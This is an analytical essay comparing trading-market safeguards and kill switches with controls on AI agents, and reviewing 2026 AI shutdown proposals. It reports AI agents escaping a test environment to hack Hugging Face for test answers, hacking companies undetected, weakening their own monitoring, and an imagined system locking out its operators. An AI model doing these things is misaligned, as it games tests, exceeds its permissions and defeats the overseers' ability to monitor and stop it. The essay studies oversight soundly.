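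The market access model fits less well as an agent acquires more general tools. An agent that can browse the web and run programs has many ways to affect the world, and a check on payments covers only one of them. When someone runs a downloaded model on a home computer, there may be no firm between the agent and the organisations it deals with. Those organisations can still run their own checks, just as Robinhood can check orders from an agent it knows nothing about.

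**Quantities that software can check.** Software can check the size of a trade or payment against a limit, but advice and persuasion have no size to check. The size of a code change is a poor guide to its danger, since one altered line can do more damage than a thousand new ones. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the blogger meelod concedes that markets are unusually measurable and gives a biased hiring screen and a misleading medical summary as examples of harms that don't exceed any obvious limit.

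A company can partly get around this by controlling which tools an agent may use instead of judging each use. meelod distinguishes what an agent may propose, what it may prepare, what it may do with approval and what it may never do. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes tool permissions and budgets for money, time and computing among an agent's basic safeguards. But permissions don't separate good uses of a tool from bad ones, so an agent allowed to publish code can publish bad code. If the company forbids the agent to publish any code, a person has to do it.

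Another objection is that an agent can carry out a harmful task in steps that each look harmless. Trading has the same problem, and the rule addresses it with a capital threshold that applies to a running total of orders. The same method works for anything that can be totaled, such as money spent, customer records opened, emails sent or files deleted. It requires somebody to keep one total per agent or customer across sessions and accounts, as brokers must when they split a limit among exchanges.

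Totals do not help when the harm comes from how steps combine. An agent might read a password file, write a short program and open a network connection. Each step is ordinary in software work, but together they could send the passwords to a stranger. To catch this, a check would need either a rule written for that combination or a judgement about what the agent is doing.

**Independence and speed.** Fixed code meets this premise most easily. *AllPath* (2026) describes a deployed trading agent whose chat component can propose an order or a change of strategy but cannot place orders directly, edit the strategy files or approve its own proposals. Automatic trades pass through a separate risk gate. This is close to the rule's requirement that customers not control the checks on their own orders.

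Independence is harder to achieve when a check needs judgement and a second AI model supplies it. Wang and Saxena cite evidence that different language models make correlated errors, so the second model may accept the first one's mistake. A deceptive document could also mislead both. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes controls beside each financial model that act within milliseconds. These range from fixed rules to AI agents, with outside auditors as a further layer. Of these safeguards, the fixed rules most resemble the Market Access Rule.

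Delay is a smaller problem for AI agents than it was for brokers. Rashie estimates that consulting a second language model adds half a second or more, which is too slow for high-frequency trading but hardly matters to an agent that takes a minute over each decision. Human approval is slower, and people tend to grant it without much scrutiny when requests are frequent. Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings without having to read them, and an employee who approves an agent's actions all day may well do the same.

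Reviewing the record afterwards is also independent, but it happens too late to block anything. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) examined 2,627 simulated positions from four AI trading agents and found that they kept to their position ceiling in 23 of 24 runs. The researchers found the one breach in the trading record. To prevent it, a pre-trade control would have had to reject the order that caused it.

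Aldridge and colleagues point out that responsibility becomes unclear when one component of an AI system gathers data, another chooses a strategy and a third executes it. The Market Access Rule avoids this problem by placing the duty on the firm that provides access, whichever component made the decision. Outside finance, the nearest equivalent is the company that uses an agent, because it grants the agent's permissions. Unless a law makes that company responsible, it can blame the model's developer, who can in turn blame the way the company set up the agent.

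An executive's signature does not ensure that the controls work, as Knight's certificate showed. An annual certification would also go out of date quickly for AI agents, because a supplier may replace the underlying model or an employee may connect a new tool, and the agent is then no longer the system the executive approved. A useful counterpart would require a new review after each such change.

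### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent may pay up to $5,000 at a time and $20,000 a day. It may read only the invoice and supplier contract folders, and it can send email.

| What happens | Relevant check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a $4,800 invoice as $48,000 | Single-payment limit | Blocked |
| The agent keeps paying the same $4,800 invoice | Daily total | Fifth payment blocked |
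| The agent tries to open the payroll folder | File permission | Blocked |
| A forged email changes a supplier's bank details, and the agent pays a thief $4,800 | Payment limits | Allowed |
| The agent emails one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor | File permission | Allowed |
| The agent wrongly tells a manager that a contract has no cancellation fee | None | Allowed |

The repeated invoice costs the company $14,400 in duplicate payments before the limit on the daily total stops them. A check for duplicates, like the one the Market Access Rule requires, would stop the second payment. A list of approved bank accounts that the agent cannot edit would stop the payment to the thief.

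The payment limit cannot detect fraud, but even without that list it caps the loss at $20,000 a day, or $400,000 over 20 working days if nobody notices. A capital threshold protects a broker in the same way, by limiting the damage from faults that nobody foresaw. The file permission does not limit the leak in this way, because the agent needs to read the contracts to do its job, and a single email could contain every price the supplier charges.

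Separating the agent's powers would help more than lowering its limits. Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* recommends a "Rule of Two", which limits an agent to two high-risk capabilities in one session. The wholesaler's agent arguably has three, since it reads messages from outsiders, opens confidential files and can send money and information out of the company. The wholesaler could give the contracts to a second agent without email or payment tools. The paying agent could then not leak them, but it also could not check an invoice against the agreed price.

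## Emergency shutdown as a model for AI

Checks made before an AI system acts catch only the harms that someone has written a limit for, and a shutdown power is meant to stop the others. Lawmakers in Washington and California proposed several such powers in 2026, a year in which AI agents broke into other companies' computer systems. In the best-known case, which OpenAI disclosed in July, an agent left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find the answers to its test.

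### The proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to be able to turn their systems off and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It covers any system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at U.S. cloud prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

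The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The bill defines four kinds of incident, and excludes anything that happens during testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
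- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires any harm. Read literally, loss of control could include an agent tidying a customer's files when nobody wanted it to. The bill guards against overreaction mainly by requiring any order to be "proportionate" to the incident.

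The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify the company's compliance.

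The House AI kill switch bill would fine companies $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports the $20 million daily fine correctly, but the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives a maximum of $20 million per violation. A company that earned $500 million a year from a model and ignored an order would owe more than a year's earnings from the model after 25 days.

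At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which may help him more in the next Congress than in this one.

California's proposal is at an earlier stage. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which told a state agency to report by 16 November on whether requiring companies to build a kill switch, checked continually by outside organisations, was feasible and likely to work. The order did not impose this requirement. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that in 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill containing the same idea.

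The recommendations came out on 18 November. Companies would develop independently verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system. The recommendations are not law, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

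The third proposal concerns financial markets. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised it in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech to a European Central Bank conference on 30 June. She considered what would happen if many AI trading agents reacted to the same event in the same way. She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, but she did not propose a rule. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of trading agents lead them to herd.

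The trading precedent has come from commentators, and no sponsor has relied on it. Of these proposals, only Breeden's refers to trading controls. The House bill, Newsom's order and his summary of the recommendations do not mention Rule 15c3-5 or trading kill switches. In the opinion article *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) defends the bill and compares it to the switches on factory machines, subways, power grids and jet skis.

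Trading offers the longest experience of stopping fast automated systems that act on the outside world. That experience applies to AI to the extent that somebody notices the fault in time, one control reaches every copy of the system, stopping leaves things in a safe state, the system does not interfere with the shutdown, and somebody has clear authority to order it.

### Noticing the fault

A fault in a trading system usually shows up in numbers the firm already tracks, such as its position or losses. Knight still took 45 minutes to stop its router. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers may not change any number its developer tracks. Newsom's order refers to agents that worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months".

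The House bill's 15-day reporting period starts only when the company learns of the incident, so it doesn't limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. California's experts recommended cutting the state's own 15-day period to 48 hours, but that would leave the same gap. Concealment is the hardest of the bill's triggers to use, because while a system is hiding something from its monitors, it is also hiding the evidence that would justify an order.

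A company can stop its own system without waiting for the government, and in a fast incident it will have to act first. Fifteen days is 480 times as long as Knight's accident lasted. A government order is more useful when the company knows about the problem but won't act, which is the situation California's recommendations address.

### Reaching every copy

A trading kill switch can cut a faulty program off from the market without turning the program off, because a firm trades on a limited number of venues and each venue can identify the firm's orders.

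Some products for AI agents use the same method. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs to work, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An operator can stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. This is the closest AI counterpart to a trading kill switch. Like the checks discussed earlier, it works only where the agent needs credentials that someone else controls.

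Shutting down an AI model is a larger task than shutting off trading. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that people could intervene at many levels, from the chips and the data centre to the network and the software. Each level has its own owner, who may not be the model's developer. For example, a cloud company might own the building and a telecoms company the network.

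Suppose a customer's agent, running on a model that its developer hosts, starts attacking other companies' servers.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's credentials | The customer | The agent's use of the customer's systems | Attacks that don't need those credentials |
| Suspend the customer's account | The developer | Everything the customer runs on the model | Other customers' work |
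| Disable the model's web tools | The developer | Web use by every customer through those tools | Other uses of the model |
| Stop running the model | The developer | Every copy it hosts | Copies on other people's computers |
| Cut power to one data centre | The data centre's operator | Everything in the building | Copies in other data centres |

Suspending the account is probably the best choice here. Cutting the power at one data centre may interrupt the attack only briefly, because large providers run the same model in several data centres and send requests elsewhere when one fails. It would also stop unrelated programs in the building. The developer can use its own software to stop the model at every site it controls.

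None of these measures reaches a copy that somebody has downloaded or stolen. The House bill would mostly miss companies that give their models away, because it covers only systems offered through a hosted service or something similar, and only those with large revenues. The Department of Homeland Security could widen this definition by rule, but it would still need to find whoever was running each copy.

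A control built into the chips could reach further. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop whatever the chip was running, regardless of who owned the chip. It would not affect chips already in use, and somebody would have to know which chips to disable. Feldgoise and colleagues note that if an agent escapes without its developer's knowledge, stopping it may take several broad measures and considerable coordination. That would be much more complicated than a broker asking an exchange to cancel its orders.

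### What a halt leaves behind

A kill switch does not undo completed trades, so a firm in Knight's position would still hold its unwanted shares. A switch can increase a firm's risk if it interrupts a hedge, a second trade that offsets the risk of the first. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of shares and means to sell $10 million of index futures against them. If the switch stops trading after the firm has sold only $4 million of futures, $6 million of its shares are unhedged, and a 3 percent fall in the market costs it $180,000. Citigroup had the same problem in 2018, when an exchange's size limit left the bank with a purchase and no matching sale.

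Kill switches can make the market less stable if many firms use them at once, even when each firm's decision is sensible. Other investors trade against market makers' orders, so if several market makers stop trading during a sharp fall, sellers have fewer buyers and prices may fall faster. Breeden's market-wide stop would avoid this problem by halting everyone together, but investors would be unable to sell or hedge until trading resumed.

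People also change their behaviour when they expect a halt. As prices approach the level that triggers a circuit breaker, investors hurry to sell before they lose the chance, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, presents a mathematical model in which a market-wide circuit breaker raises volatility near the threshold and increases the chance of reaching it. China abandoned its market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 after four trading days, two of which the breaker had cut short. On the second of those two days, prices reached the final threshold within minutes of trading resuming after a 15-minute pause. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the episode suggests a magnet effect but does not prove one.

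Something similar could happen with AI if the public could see a shutdown coming. Customers might rush to finish work or copy data, adding load at the worst time. A company close to a legal threshold might also be slower to classify a problem as an incident. Nobody has yet had much chance to observe either effect.

Stopping an AI agent can leave a job half done. If the wholesaler's agent in the earlier example stops after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, an employee may pay it again. A duplicate payment is easy to fix, but an interrupted change to a hospital's records or a power company's software might not be. CSET draws a comparison with industry, where refineries and chemical plants have automatic emergency shutdowns and engineers design the plants to be safe when they stop. Few companies that rely on AI models have designed their operations that way.

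The House bill would partly address this problem by requiring the department, when it writes the rules, to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Returning to an earlier version could be much less disruptive than a shutdown if the old version does not share the fault and customers' software still works with it.

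### Interference

Knight's staff struggled to stop the router, but the software did nothing to prevent them. Trading experience therefore provides almost no evidence about systems that work against their own shutdown. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that, in two cases, its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

The House bill would make interference with a shutdown a reportable incident, which addresses a danger that trading rules had no reason to cover, but it would not make a switch harder to defeat. The *Washington Examiner* op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with an imagined AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. A switch that relied on those passwords would be useless, but one at the network or the power supply might still work. The Market Access Rule applies the same principle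 by keeping control of the checks away from the customer whose orders are being checked.

MuleSoft says that its stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A convincing test would need an agent that does try, because a drill with a cooperative agent shows only that the order works when the agent doesn't resist. California's plan to have outside organisations verify shutdown procedures would be more valuable if those organisations tested the procedures on systems that resist shutdown.

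Another objection is that a compulsory switch gives attackers a new target. An opinion article in CyberScoop compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that let officials read protected messages. The comparison is weak because the bill would not give the government access to a company's systems. The department would send an order, and the company's own staff would carry it out. But a fast way to disconnect every customer would attract saboteurs, so companies would have to guard it.

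### Authority to give the order

The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The US government had a comparable gap when, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone because it could not check users' nationality on that scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The article summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's criticism that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

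Lieu cites the episode as an argument for the bill because, he argues, the government should not have to invent procedures during an emergency. In his account, the government had concluded that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks, and its only options were to do nothing or to shut the models down worldwide.

But the bill as written would not have covered the June case. The Secretary may give an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", but Lieu describes the June decision as based on what the models might make possible. The bill also leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged, so the government could improvise in the same way again.

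The bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach either. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems offered to others. The bill defines red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, as taking place in a "controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that this exclusion does not cover an agent on another company's servers. But the exclusion for "other structured testing" has no such condition, and an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. Timing may explain the gap, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The department could later extend the rules to unreleased models, but only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing.

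Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off or when its use would be justified. The House bill names the official who would use it and sets out the appeals. It also lists options for what to turn off, limited by the word "proportionate". Its criteria for when to act are both too broad and too narrow, since they could cover a harmless loss of control but would not cover a grave danger that has not yet produced an incident.

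The other proposals are vaguer. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* observes that identifying an "emergency" under California's standard requires judgement rather than measurement. It makes the same point about "serious and immediate danger", the standard in the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal that three House members outlined on 19 November. Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because nobody can list every dangerous event in advance. Trading firms have an easier task, since they can tie an automatic stop to a dollar figure.

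Supporters reply that a shutdown would be the last step. Lieu says the government would first slow the model down or restrict access, and would shut it down only if nothing less worked. This is a good answer to much of the worry about disruption, since suspending one account lets everyone else keep working. However, although the bill requires the department to consider staged measures when it writes the rules, it does not require the Secretary to try the milder ones first.

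Rehearsing a shutdown would help whichever powers lawmakers adopt. Bureau of AI recommends that companies write down what would trigger a shutdown and name a decision-maker and a deputy. It then recommends talking through an imagined incident before trying a live drill, in which companies record how long the shutdown takes and what else stops working. California's experts would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. The House bill would require the capability and have the department publish voluntary standards for using it, but would not require a drill. Knight's staff searched for the fault while the router was still trading, a mistake they might well have avoided if they had practised disconnecting first.
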